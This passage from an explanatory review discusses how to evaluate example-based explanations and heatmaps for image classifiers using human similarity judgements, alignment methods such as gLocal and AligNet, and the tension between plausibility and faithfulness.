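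A perceptual distance also doesn't measure whether a change matters to a doctor. A small tumour may barely alter how a scan looks overall, while a medically irrelevant difference in brightness may alter the whole scan. Kelly and colleagues plan to test whether clinicians find the images useful for checking a classifier.

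## How can human judgement be built into the ground truth or the model?

Researchers can build human judgement into the test by asking people which images are alike and scoring explanations against their answers instead of the labels. They can also build it into the model by training it to place images that people find alike close together in its embedding. For the deer query, the new test would give credit for the empty forest if most participants chose it. The retrained model might no longer place the forest closest, so that the explanation presents the snow deer, but its explanations would not describe the original model.

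### Which images should people compare?

Most pairs of images are clearly dissimilar, so asking people to judge random pairs wastes their time. In *Efficient Discovery and Effective Evaluation of Visual Perceptual Similarity*, Barkan, Reiss and colleagues (2023) had fashion experts judge 2,000 random pairs of clothing photographs, and the experts found only two pairs similar. Judging every pair is also impractical. With 1,000 queries and a catalogue of 10,000 images, an expert who took 15 seconds per pair and worked without a break would need more than four and a half years.

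Barkan and colleagues used six vision models to each retrieve the six catalogue images closest to a query, and experts judged only those images. This gave 54,170 pairs for 2,000 queries, and the experts labelled 84.8% of them similar. Another set of queries brought the total to more than 110,000 pairs. Every expert reviewed every pair. The majority vote set the label, and a tie counted as "not similar".

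Earlier tests in this field used product labels and gave a method credit for finding other photographs of the same item. A model could therefore get a perfect score by retrieving those photographs first and filling the rest of the list with clothes that look nothing like the item.

Letting models propose the pairs creates a bias of its own. If a new model finds six excellent matches that none of the original six proposed, nobody has judged them, and a test that counts unjudged images as wrong gives the new model zero. Barkan and colleagues recommend scoring only the judged images, by how often a model ranks a similar one above a dissimilar one:

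ROC-AUC = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs of one similar and one dissimilar image

Suppose a model ranks two similar images 1st and 4th, and two dissimilar ones 2nd and 9th. In three of the four pairs of one similar and one dissimilar image, the similar image ranks higher, so the score is 0.75. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

This is fairer to newcomers, but it can't credit them for good matches that the original models missed. It may even put the original models at a disadvantage, because every dissimilar image in the set is one that at least one of them mistakenly ranked among its top six. For a small comparison of explanation methods, the cleanest solution is to pool the images from every method and have people judge them all without knowing which method chose which.

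Triplets need to be suitably difficult. Three random photographs often contain one obvious outlier, which almost any model can identify. Wang and colleagues used a language model to write variations of an image description and an image generator to turn them into pictures, so that the three images differed moderately in several ways at once. Other models then generated a list of aspects to compare, such as pose or lighting. The procedure is inexpensive, but those models can miss some aspects.

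### Stating the question and counting the votes

If a question doesn't say in which respect to compare the images, it mixes answers based on appearance with answers based on the kind of thing shown. Wang and colleagues named the aspect in each question, including "overall" as one aspect. They also let annotators answer "can't tell". If at least three of the five annotators did so, the team dropped that aspect for that triplet. Otherwise it dropped only the "can't tell" votes and converted the remaining votes into shares.

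Keeping the shares is better than keeping only the winner. Suppose that 60% of people leave out the empty forest, 30% leave out the snow deer and 10% leave out the query. A majority label would treat this triplet like one on which everybody agreed. The chance that two people picked at random give the same answer is

agreement = p₁² + p₂² + p₃²

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three shares. Here that is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.46. Unanimous votes would give 1 and an even split would give one third.

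A model can do better than 46% on this triplet by always leaving out the forest, since 60% of people do the same. The 46% measures how well one person's answer predicts another's, and the 60% is the most that any fixed answer can achieve. Papers report both kinds of number as a human ceiling, so readers need to check which one is being used. For both THINGS and Levels, researchers also used a third method, which compares each person with the majority of the others. With many raters, it would also give about 60% here. With only a few, the majority is unreliable and the result tends to be lower.

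With only a few votes, the agreement formula gives too high a number. Suppose five people vote 3, 1 and 1. The formula gives 0.44, but five people form ten different pairs, and only three of those pairs agree, which is 0.30. The formula is too generous because it can pick the same person twice. With n votes, the corrected value is

corrected agreement = (n × agreement − 1) / (n − 1)

Wang and colleagues report a human consensus of 67.5%, calculated with the uncorrected formula from about five votes per question. The correction reduces it to roughly 59%. The corrected figure is an estimate because the number of votes varied slightly, but the correction matters when models score in the same range.

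Only one person answered each of Born and colleagues' trials, so they estimated a ceiling by grouping trials whose images had the same class labels and averaging the largest vote share in each group. This assumes that all photographs of a class are interchangeable, which human similarity judgements call into question. Mixing different photographs can lower the estimate, and having few answers per group can raise it.

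### Cheaper human data

CIFAR-10H is a set of human labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. For each image, it records how many people chose each class instead of a single right answer, so a blurred photograph might be labelled 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% deer. Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal*, report that it contains 511,400 classifications by 2,571 people, or about 50 per image.

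Scoring classifiers against these shares can change which one looks better. Suppose one model gives the blurred photograph probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and another gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the label is just "cat", the losses are 0.11 and 0.51, so the more confident model does better. If the loss weights each class by its share of the votes, the losses are 1.26 and 0.90, so the more cautious model does better.

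The shares record how people classify each image, not which images they find alike. The query deer and the snow deer would both be close to 100% deer, which leaves out everything that distinguishes them. CIFAR-10H can therefore help with ambiguous images, but not with distinguishing a good example-based explanation from a poor one within a class.

Olmo and colleagues used a much cheaper method, paying 50 online workers $2 each for about ten minutes' work. For each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, workers saw a grid of 36 sample images and rated how reasonable it would be to mistake that class for each of the other nine. This gave at most 4,500 scores. The researchers then used the average ratings as weights in the loss, so that mistaking a truck for a car adds less to the loss than mistaking it for a frog.

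The class-level ratings also reduced accuracy less. The ordinary network classified 91.9% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, and the one with class-level ratings 91.2%. Accuracy fell to 83.6% with weights that averaged the CIFAR-10H votes over each class, and to 86.0% with WordNet similarities. Class-level ratings are a sensible choice for judging which mistakes seem absurd. But they give every deer-truck pair the same similarity, so an evaluator who needs to compare individual images still has to ask people about individual images.

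### Metrics that stand in for people

DreamSim, which Stephanie Fu and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a perceptual metric trained on human judgements of computer-generated images. These images differ in larger ways than the distorted patches used to train LPIPS, for example in content and arrangement. On the triplets of Wang and colleagues, DreamSim matched a random annotator 50.5% of the time, about four percentage points more than LPIPS, and neither metric takes the aspect into account.

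Wang and colleagues' metric, TPIPS, takes the question as an input, so it can pair different images when asked about colour than when asked about pose. They trained an existing image-and-text model to predict the annotators' vote shares for a named aspect. TPIPS matched a random annotator about 64.7% of the time, 2.8 points below the reported 67.5%. The best existing model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 58.4%.

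By the corrected figure of about 59%, Gemini predicted an annotator's answer about as well as another annotator would, and TPIPS predicted it better. The best possible fixed answers would score higher still, so there is room for improvement. In a second test, which compared the outputs of 17 image programs not seen in training, TPIPS scored 10.0 points below the reported human consensus.

The metric also does not always separate one aspect of similarity from another. When it was supposed to compare only the number of objects, it rated a photograph of two ducks as more similar to another pair of ducks than to pairs of other things. An evaluator who used it to score explanations by a single aspect could therefore unknowingly reward matches in the kind of object. A metric makes it practical to screen thousands of examples, but people should check a sample of the results.

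### Fitting a model's embedding to human choices

The simplest way to change the model is to leave the network alone and transform its embeddings. Each embedding x becomes

x′ = Wx + b

where W is a table of learned numbers and b is a learned shift. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, learned W and b from the odd-one-out choices in THINGS. For each triplet, they turned the three similarities into probabilities with exponentials and calculated

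global loss = −log p(the pair that the person kept together)

If a person leaves out the forest in the invented deer triplet, the pair they kept has a probability of 0.35 and the loss is 1.04. Suppose the transformation lowers the query's similarity to the forest from 0.71 to 0.50 and raises its similarity to the snow deer from 0.62 to 0.90. The pair's probability then rises to 0.45, and the loss falls to 0.80.

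Minimizing this loss with no other constraint, which the researchers call the naive transform, badly damaged the model's representations. Only 12.2% of ImageNet images kept the same nearest neighbour. THINGS triplets combine random objects, so people mostly separate broad kinds of things, and nothing in the loss preserves the difference between two similar birds.

The researchers' solution, the gLocal transform, adds two terms:

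total loss = (1 − α) × global loss + α × local loss + λ × drift

The local loss converts each ImageNet image's similarities to the other images into probabilities, before and after the transformation. It grows as the two sets of probabilities diverge, and close neighbours count most. The drift term grows as W departs from uniform scaling, which would leave the arrangement of the images unchanged. The weights α and λ set the balance between the terms.

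The table shows results for one large version of CLIP. Few-shot accuracy is the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on five images per class, averaged over several datasets. Anomaly detection means distinguishing images of one class from images of all other classes, and is scored by ROC-AUC.

| Measure | Original | Naive transform | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on THINGS | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
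| Few-shot accuracy | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Anomaly detection | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| Images that keep their nearest neighbour | 100% | 12.2% | 76.3% |

A model can be made more human-like without getting worse at other tasks, contrary to a common objection. The naive transform did lower few-shot accuracy by 20 points, but with gLocal the same model agreed with people just as often and did slightly better on the other tasks than it had with no transform. The benefit was less reliable for networks trained on ImageNet labels, which improved on tests with broad classes but hardly at all on the others. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these networks' embeddings lack the concepts people use, in which case no reweighting could add them.

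gLocal leaves the nearest neighbour unchanged for three-quarters of images, so an example-based explanation that presents the nearest neighbour would usually show the same picture as before, even if that picture was a strange match. The method improves how a model arranges broad categories, which matters more for measuring agreement on THINGS than for choosing between two close candidates.

### AligNet: from a teacher to new networks

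AligNet, the method in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, changes the networks themselves. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers fit a transformation like the one above to a large model trained on images and text, which becomes the teacher. Instead of single answers, the teacher learns estimated probabilities for each THINGS triplet, so it also learns which triplets divide people.
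2. The teacher embeds ImageNet's training images, and an algorithm sorts them into clusters of similar things.
3. The researchers form new triplets from two images in one cluster and one image in another. The teacher gives each possible answer a probability.
4. Other networks, the students, train on these triplets until their probabilities resemble the teacher's. A penalty keeps their learned numbers close to the original ones.

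The teacher lets the researchers turn a limited number of human answers into as many machine answers as they want. Its imitation of human judgement is good but imperfect: it agreed with people on 61.7% of held-out THINGS triplets, and it passes its mistakes on to the students.

The students improved most where they had been weakest. On coarse triplets from Levels, they all now matched the majority choice 65.7% to 68.6% of the time, above the human figure of 61.9%. On fine triplets, they reached 58.9% to 62.9%, still below the human figure of 65.9%, and DINOv1's score did not change. At class boundaries, the captioning network CapPa rose from 70.4% to about 93%, while the largest ImageNet classifier was already at that level.

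The students also became better at recognising difficult triplets. On coarse triplets, the correlation between their uncertainty and people's response times rose from under 0.2 to about 0.5. In a separate experiment, every participant sided with an aligned network more often than with a comparison network when the two disagreed about a triplet. This is good evidence that the students learned something about people and didn't just learn to imitate the teacher.

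Accuracy also rose on other tasks. Four networks were each tested on ten datasets with a single labelled example per class, and accuracy rose in 32 of the 40 cases. It did not rise in the other eight, so the benefit is worth checking for any particular task. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that people recognise but models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points.

This kind of alignment favours similarity of category over similarity of appearance. After this training, for example, the classifier that had placed lizards near plants placed them near other animals. The same change would presumably move the query deer away from the empty forest and towards the snow deer. That suits a user who expects an explanation to show another deer, but not one who wants to see which training photographs look most like the query.

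### Letting similarity depend on context

Both methods still give every image a fixed position. The model of Born and colleagues changes the comparison itself when the context changes. It calculates the similarity of two images as

s = x₁ᵀ A x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are their embeddings after a learned transformation, and A is a table of weights that a small network produces from the context image. If A has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the formula gives the ordinary cosine similarity. Other values make some features count for more, such as those that separate animals from vehicles.

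The table shows how often three versions of the same classifier agreed with people, with and without AligNet's training.

| Version of the model | Original ViT | ViT after AligNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged embedding | 38.6% | 57.9% |
| With a learned transformation | 46.0% | 58.5% |
| With the context image as well | 53.9% | 67.2% |

AligNet made a larger difference than context for this network, but context added eight or nine points with or without AligNet. An embedding that fits people's average judgement therefore still misses something that depends on context.

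When preparing the data, Born and colleagues assumed that the two photographs a participant chose as most like the query were also more like each other than like the rest. This assumption may have distorted these results. A participant whose query was the deer in the woods could reasonably choose both the deer in the snow and the empty forest. Those two photographs have little in common, but the converted data would still record them as the closest pair.

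### Do aligned neighbours lead to better decisions?

Agreement on triplets is only useful to someone checking a classifier if it leads to better examples. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, tested this directly. They trained networks to classify images and to reproduce human similarity judgements at the same time. A person sees a reference image r and says that image a is closer to it than image b. The loss for that judgement is

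triplet loss = max(d(r, a) − d(r, b) + 1, 0)

where d is the distance between embeddings. If a is at distance 2.0 and b at 2.5, the loss is 0.5, and it reaches zero once b is at least 1 farther away than a. The full loss gives equal weight to this term and to the ordinary cross-entropy for the labels. Liu and colleagues compared the combined network with one trained only on labels and one trained only on similarity judgements.

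They distinguish two uses of neighbours. To justify its prediction, the system shows the nearest training image from the predicted class. To give neutral decision support, it shows the nearest image from every class, hides its prediction and leaves the decision to the person. Neighbours that look unlike the query are a problem for both uses.

Before involving people, the researchers ran a simulation using 2,000 drawings of two made-up insect species. The species differ in head and body size, while tail length and texture are irrelevant. The simulated person always chose the example that seemed closest and gave its label as the answer. The researchers varied the weight this person gave to each feature to control how well the person's sense of similarity fitted the task. The table shows the simulated person's accuracy with neutral support.

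| How well the person's similarity fits the task | Labels only | Similarity only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (attends only to irrelevant features) | 75.3% | 56.8% | 75.9% |
| 83% | 89.6% | 80.7% | 92.8% |
| 92% | 89.7% | 86.8% | 94.9% |
| 100% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |

The combined network did at least as well as the others at every level, but it hardly improved on labels alone when the person attended only to irrelevant features. Training on similarity alone was worse than training on labels unless the person's sense of similarity fitted the task perfectly.

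A further test shows a risk in using human accuracy to measure how good an explanation is. The system presented the nearest image from the class it predicted and the farthest image from the other class. With the combined network, the simulated person was right 100% of the time, even when attending only to tails and texture. The network was always right about these insects, and a network that can predict what people find similar can lead them to its own answer, even if they understand nothing about the task. Liu and colleagues used this set-up only to measure the quality of the embeddings, and say that it could be unethical in practice.

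Liu and colleagues then tested people on two tasks, telling butterflies from moths and recognising pneumonia in chest X-rays. With the combined network's neighbours, laypeople classified 79.1% of the X-rays correctly, which they report as 15.3% higher than with neighbours from the network trained only on labels. For butterflies and moths, accuracy was 34.8% higher than with the label-trained network's neighbours and 17.8% higher than with a random baseline.

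The last two figures imply that the label-trained network's neighbours were worse than the random baseline. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that neighbours made people less accurate on dog breeds, although people in that study also saw the classifier's prediction. The figures also suggest that the problem is partly which neighbours people see, not the use of neighbours in itself.

The study is the most direct evidence that alignment can make example-based explanations more useful, but each task had only two classes, and hiding the prediction encouraged participants to go by similarity. Radiologists know which details of an X-ray matter, so they may gain less from images that look alike to laypeople, or may need neighbours based on their own judgements.

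One version of the method also reintroduced the labels by using them to filter annotators' answers. Annotators sometimes say that an image from another class is closer to the reference than one from the same class. Liu and colleagues tried removing such answers before training, and did so for the simulated results above. This filter would have removed the answer of a participant who matched the query deer with the empty forest. Filtering makes sense if the aim is a correct diagnosis, but the remaining answers reflect human judgements of similarity only where they agree with the labels.

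### When a good fit hides the right model

Researchers also use fitted transformations to decide which network is most like people. If a flexible transformation can rearrange any network's embedding to fit human answers, a high score may reflect the transformation more than the network. Avitan and Golan (2025) tested this in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, using a case in which they knew the right answer.

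One study fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million THINGS judgements and adjusted each to be about as inconsistent as people are. It then used one network in place of the human participants to generate answers. All 20 networks, including the one that had produced the answers, learned a new transformation of their original embeddings from these answers. If the procedure works, the network that produced the answers should predict new ones best.

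With millions of triplets, the network that had produced the answers came out best less than 80% of the time. That is far better than the 5% expected from guessing, but more data no longer helped. Some networks tended to come out best on answers that others had produced, so the errors were not random. Avitan and Golan trace them mainly to how much the transformation rearranged each embedding and how many independent directions the embedding used afterwards.

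This undermines the claim that the best-fitting network was the most human-like to begin with, but not the use of AligNet or gLocal to build a more human-like model, where the fit is the goal. Several networks in the THINGS comparisons scored within a point or two of one another after fitting, and such small differences are weak evidence of which network is more human-like. Reporting scores from both before and after fitting would show how much of each network's score comes from the transformation.

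### Whose explanation is it?

Using an aligned model only for explanations creates another problem. If a hospital kept its original classifier for diagnoses and used an aligned network to find similar X-rays, doctors would see convincing matches, but the classifier would not have used that network's measure of similarity. Liu and colleagues call this persuasion instead of justification, and they trained a single network for both jobs to avoid it. Michalski and colleagues' system for splitting mixed prototypes follows the same principle, since it changes the network that makes the prediction.

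Even with a shared embedding, the neighbours don't produce the prediction. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) changes this by replacing the network's final step with a simple classifier, such as a vote among the nearest training examples. The examples shown are then the ones that decided the answer, as long as the system shows all of them. If 50 neighbours vote and the user sees three, those three may even favour a different class.

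In tests with seven language models on two text tasks, these simple classifiers were mostly about as accurate as the original networks, although some did significantly worse. The tests did not include images. Su and colleagues say that the examples explain the new classifier and not the network it replaced, and the two can give different answers to the same input.

The same limit applies to every aligned model. The picture of a deer in snow may accurately explain the aligned model's answers. But if the original classifier relied on woodland, people still need the picture of an empty forest to understand why it labelled last year's photographs as it did.

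## When is human judgement the wrong standard for an explanation?

If a classifier relies on a cue that people ignore, a faithful explanation should look wrong to them. The more clearly an explanation shows the cue, the worse they will rate it, so a test based on human judgement favours methods that hide what users most need to know. This objection applies to ratings and similarity judgements as much as to labels and outlines because, as *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out, people's prior knowledge doesn't depend on the model either.

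### A correct heatmap with a low score

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment* (2024), created a case in which they knew the right explanation. They added a small coloured square to the top-left corner of every MNIST digit, making two versions of the dataset, and trained a small network on each. In the first version each digit had its own colour, such as red for 0 and orange for 1. In the second the colours were random.

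On test images with matching colours, the colour-trained network was right 99.6% of the time and the other network 98.1%. When the colours were random, the other network's accuracy stayed at 98.1% but the colour-trained network's fell to 46.1%, so the colour-trained network had relied heavily on the squares.

The researchers then used the same method to make heatmaps for both networks, marking the pixels where a small change would affect the output most. The table shows how often the brightest point fell on the digit in images with matching colours, and how often it fell on the square in images with random colours.

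| Network trained on | Brightest point on the digit | Brightest point on the square |
|---|---|---|
| Matching colours | 4.8% | 93.7% |
| Random colours | 69.9% | 0.0% |

Anyone asked what makes an image a 3 would point to the digit. By that standard, the heatmaps for the colour-trained network are nearly always wrong, although they correctly show that it used the square. A method that ignored the network and traced the white digit would score 100% for both networks, but it would not reveal that one of them used the squares.

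Bang and colleagues avoid this mistake by using the score to grade the network, not the heatmap. They trained two networks to detect smiles, one of them on photographs in which nearly all the smiling people had black hair. The two had similar accuracy on test photographs with the same bias. But the heatmap's brightest point never fell on the mouth for the network that had learned the bias, while it did 26.3% of the time for the other. Comparing heatmaps with human expectations can therefore reveal something about a model, but only if the heatmaps are faithful, because otherwise a low score could result from the heatmap method rather than the network.

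### Does the score grade the model or the method?

According to Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, scores based on human outlines mainly grade the model. They started with a network trained to recognise lung conditions in chest X-rays. Radiologists had outlined the relevant areas in a separate set of images, and the researchers used 668 of these to train the network further with the loss

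loss = classification loss + α × ‖heatmap − outline‖²

where α sets how much the outlines count. This rewards the network for heatmaps that match the radiologists' outlines. For another version of the network they inverted the outlines, which rewards heatmaps that mark everything else. They then made GradCAM heatmaps for new X-rays. The hit rate in the table is the share of images in which the brightest point fell inside the outline.

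| Version of the network | Collapsed lung tissue: ROC-AUC | Hit rate | Widened area around the heart: ROC-AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Trained towards the outlines | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Trained away from the outlines | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

With the same heatmap method and networks that classified about equally well, the hit rate for the heart area ranged from 0 to 93%. Baniecki and colleagues use this result to challenge Saporta and colleagues' 2022 conclusion that heatmap methods locate disease too poorly for doctors to rely on them. The networks themselves may have relied on the wrong parts of the images. Using features that radiologists ignore is not always a fault either, since those features may be a real sign of disease that nobody knew about.

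The experiment is good evidence that the score depends on the model, but it doesn't establish that the score measures what the model relies on. The extra training acted directly on the heatmaps, so it may have changed what GradCAM displays without changing much about how the network reaches its answers. The equal accuracy doesn't rule that out. The paper notes that developers can alter a model's explanations without loss of performance.

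The heatmap method also matters. In a larger experiment with three network designs and four methods, the difference between training towards the outlines and training away from them depended on both the design and the method. Bang and colleagues found something similar with ImageNet classifiers, where overlap with the box around the object ranged from 0 to 0.2 with their simple gradient method and from 0.1 to 0.6 with GradCAM. Such a score therefore depends on both the model and the method. Evaluators comparing methods must at least hold the model fixed, and even then the highest score may go to a method that finds objects well but explains the model badly.

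### Do human ratings track faithfulness?

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, collected enough ratings to check this directly. Their dataset, PASTA, contains 633,000 ratings of about 21,100 explanations, made by applying 20 methods to 1,000 images and several classifiers. Fourteen of the methods make heatmaps, and the other six list concepts such as "wheel" or "beak". Five people rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on six questions. The first was whether the explanation was consistent with how the rater would explain the predicted class, which is close to a definition of plausibility. Others were whether people could trust the explanation and whether it was easy to understand.

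The researchers also trained a network to predict the most common rating. An existing image-and-text model turns the photograph and its heatmap, or a sentence listing the concepts, into an embedding, and a small network converts that into a rating. They tested it on images and methods not used in training. For the first question, the best version's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the most common rating, against 0.84 for a randomly chosen rater. The human figure is probably too high, because each rater's own vote helps determine the most common rating. For ease of understanding, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.72. The learned score is therefore only a rough substitute for human raters.

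To measure faithfulness, the researchers altered parts of each image and recorded how much the classifier's confidence changed. If a heatmap is faithful, altering the pixels it marks as important should change the confidence a lot, and altering the others should change it little. They altered the images in four ways, including adding black patches and random noise. For the first four questions, the correlations between faithfulness and the ratings ranged from 0.03 to 0.11, so faithfulness accounted for at most about 1% of the variation in ratings. The researchers conclude that human ratings and faithfulness measures capture different aspects of an explanation, since raters can't see how a model reaches its answers.

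### Two qualities or one bad measure?

Ratings and faithfulness measures can have a low correlation even when both are good. Suppose each of the two digit networks has two heatmaps, one that marks the digit and one that marks the square. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the colour-trained network uses only the square. A heatmap gets a 1 for each quality it has.

| What the network relies on | What the heatmap marks | Faithful | Plausible |
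|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Digit | 1 | 1 |
| Digit | Square | 0 | 0 |
| Square | Digit | 0 | 1 |
| Square | Square | 1 | 0 |

Every score in the table is correct, but the correlation between the last two columns is zero because half of the plausible heatmaps and half of the implausible ones are faithful. If both networks relied on the digit, the correlation would be 1. Even when two measures are perfect, the correlation between them depends on how often models use the cues that people expect.

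Poor measurement can also produce a low correlation, because random errors in either measure pull it towards zero. In PASTA, the faithfulness measures are more suspect than the ratings. For the first question, the correlation was 0.11 with black patches but below 0.04 with each of the other alterations, so the result depends on which alteration is used. The ratings did correlate with how much a heatmap changed when the researchers added noise to the image (rank correlation about −0.3), which means that people tended to prefer stable heatmaps. The data can't show how much of the low correlation reflects a real difference between the two qualities and how much is error.

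Either way, evaluators lose information if they average the two scores. When the network relies on the square, both heatmaps in the table average 0.5, although one shows the problem and the other doesn't. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, cites several papers that warn against confusing plausibility with correctness, and Jacovi and Goldberg call this confusion dangerous. Kazmierczak and colleagues propose plotting the human score on one axis and faithfulness on the other, which would distinguish the two heatmaps.

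### Why faithfulness is not enough

The purpose of an explanation is to inform people, so one that they misread fails even if it is faithful. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues this on the grounds that an explanation has to be useful, that it can't be useful unless people understand it, and that they won't understand it unless it is plausible. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users never asked to understand how the algorithm works. It suggests that they may gain more from an explanation that makes sense in their situation than from complete technical detail, but accepts that such an explanation can be meaningful without being faithful or true.

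Jin and colleagues found that implausible explanations troubled neurosurgeons who used heatmaps to assess a model that graded brain tumours. The surgeons preferred heatmaps that missed some important features to heatmaps that also marked irrelevant areas. When a heatmap marked part of the tumour, they could supply the missing reasoning themselves. For example, they could reason that the area showed enhancement, which is a sign of a high-grade tumour, and that the model therefore predicted a high grade. When a heatmap marked tissue outside the tumour, they had no medical knowledge to connect the area to the prediction.

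Jin and colleagues blame the form of the explanation, because a heatmap shows only a location and leaves the reader to work out the rest. They don't conclude that heatmaps should mark what doctors expect. A description of what the model detected at that location could make even a surprising reason understandable. In their comparison, an explanation should use human language but need not say what a human would say.

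The coloured squares support this view. A square in the corner is an absurd reason for calling an image a 3, but anyone who looks at a few of the heatmaps can work out what the network is doing. Plausibility therefore makes an explanation easier to understand but is not strictly necessary. Some cues, such as the traces of JPEG compression that Hoffmann and colleagues planted in bird photographs, are harder to convey than a square, so an explanation has to name them.

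### Plausibility as a goal

Jin and colleagues object mainly to making plausibility the goal. People normally assume that a good reason suggests a good decision. That assumption fails if a method gives convincing explanations whether the model is right or wrong. Users who don't notice will trust the model too much, and those who do notice may stop trusting it even when it is right.

In an invented example, a model makes 100 predictions, 80 of them right, and a user accepts a prediction whenever its explanation looks plausible. The user can then accept wrong predictions because their explanations look plausible.

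| Method | Plausible when the model is right | Plausible when the model is wrong | Average plausibility | Correct decisions by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 95% | 77 |
| B | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76% | 88 |

Method A scores higher on plausibility, but its user makes fewer correct decisions than someone who accepts every prediction and is right 80 times. Method B's user makes more correct decisions than the model alone because implausible explanations expose most of the errors. Jin and colleagues therefore want evaluators to measure how closely plausibility tracks the quality of the model's decisions, and to use people's expectations as a step in testing usefulness. They argue for this without new experiments. The approach also requires faithful explanations, since a method could produce strange heatmaps for wrong answers without revealing anything about how the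 model reached them.

Kazmierczak and colleagues tried out what happens when a method pursues human approval. They modified RISE, which covers random parts of an image and gives more weight to the masks that leave the classifier confident. The new weight was

weight = λ × predicted human rating + (1 − λ) × classifier's confidence

When λ is 1, the classifier no longer affects the weights. At that setting, the heatmaps marked some areas without any basis and omitted others. The researchers warn that such explanations neglect what the model actually does.

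A milder use of the ratings did not measurably harm faithfulness. For each image, the researchers chose the existing explanation with the highest predicted rating. The chosen explanations had an average faithfulness of 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all of them. This is roughly what one would expect if ratings and faithfulness are almost unrelated. Choosing the more agreeable of two equally faithful explanations does no harm, as long as someone has checked that they are faithful.

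### Whose judgement counts?

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) points out that plausibility depends on the user's knowledge and biases. PASTA's ratings came from 24 people aged 19 to 37, all in India and trained in deep learning and explanation methods. One question asked them whether many people could understand the explanation regardless of their country or culture, but a small group from one country can only guess at that.

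An answer that everyone agrees on may still have several acceptable reasons. Bang and colleagues trained three networks to detect smiles, and all three were right 92% to 93% of the time. The brightest point of the heatmap fell on the mouth in 84.0% of photographs for one network, but for another it fell on the mouth in 0.2% and on the nose in 54.3%. An evaluator who accepts only the mouth would fail the second network, although people can also recognise a smile from the rest of the face.

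In medicine, a layperson's judgement may be of little use, but specialists disagree too. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, in *Dissimilar Similarities* (2024), asked two radiologists and two orthopaedic surgeons to compare X-rays of the spine. For each of 18 base cases of suspected vertebral damage, the researchers used a trained network's embeddings to find four similar cases, 72 in all. The specialists rated each case's clinical similarity to its base case from 1 to 4, considering the part of the spine, the features of any fracture and anything else that might help with the diagnosis.

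In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The two surgeons | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| The two radiologists | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Radiologists and surgeons | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Cosine similarity and the specialists | 0.41 | 0.43 |

The network's cosine similarities matched the specialists' judgements less well than the specialists matched one another. This comparison puts the network at some disadvantage, because the network had already selected all 72 cases as close matches, and a narrow range of similarity tends to lower correlations. But the specialists also found the cases unhelpful for interpreting the base case, rating their usefulness 2 out of 4 on average.

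Cabitza and colleagues recommend collecting similarity judgements only from recognised experts with a strong common background. The surgeons' results fit that advice, but the radiologists agreed less with each other than with the surgeons. The study had two people from each specialty, too few to separate the effect of training from differences between individuals.

The purpose of a comparison matters as well as the expertise of the people making it. *An AI-Human Similarity Database for Studying Context-Dependent Representational Alignment in Medical Imaging* (Del Sordo, Daggett and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of odd-one-out judgements on microscope images of tissue. The images in each triplet show the same disease in the narrow condition, the same tissue with different diseases in the intermediate condition, and different tissues and diseases in the broad condition. The researchers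 also gave the triplets to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that can process images, and collected the models' stated reasons.

Del Sordo and colleagues report that these conditions change which images people see as similar, although their conference abstract doesn't quantify the effect. A single set of human answers therefore can't serve as the standard for every medical explanation. To test whether an explanation helps doctors compare cases of one disease, researchers should collect judgements on images of that disease, because people comparing different tissues may rely on features that all of those cases share.
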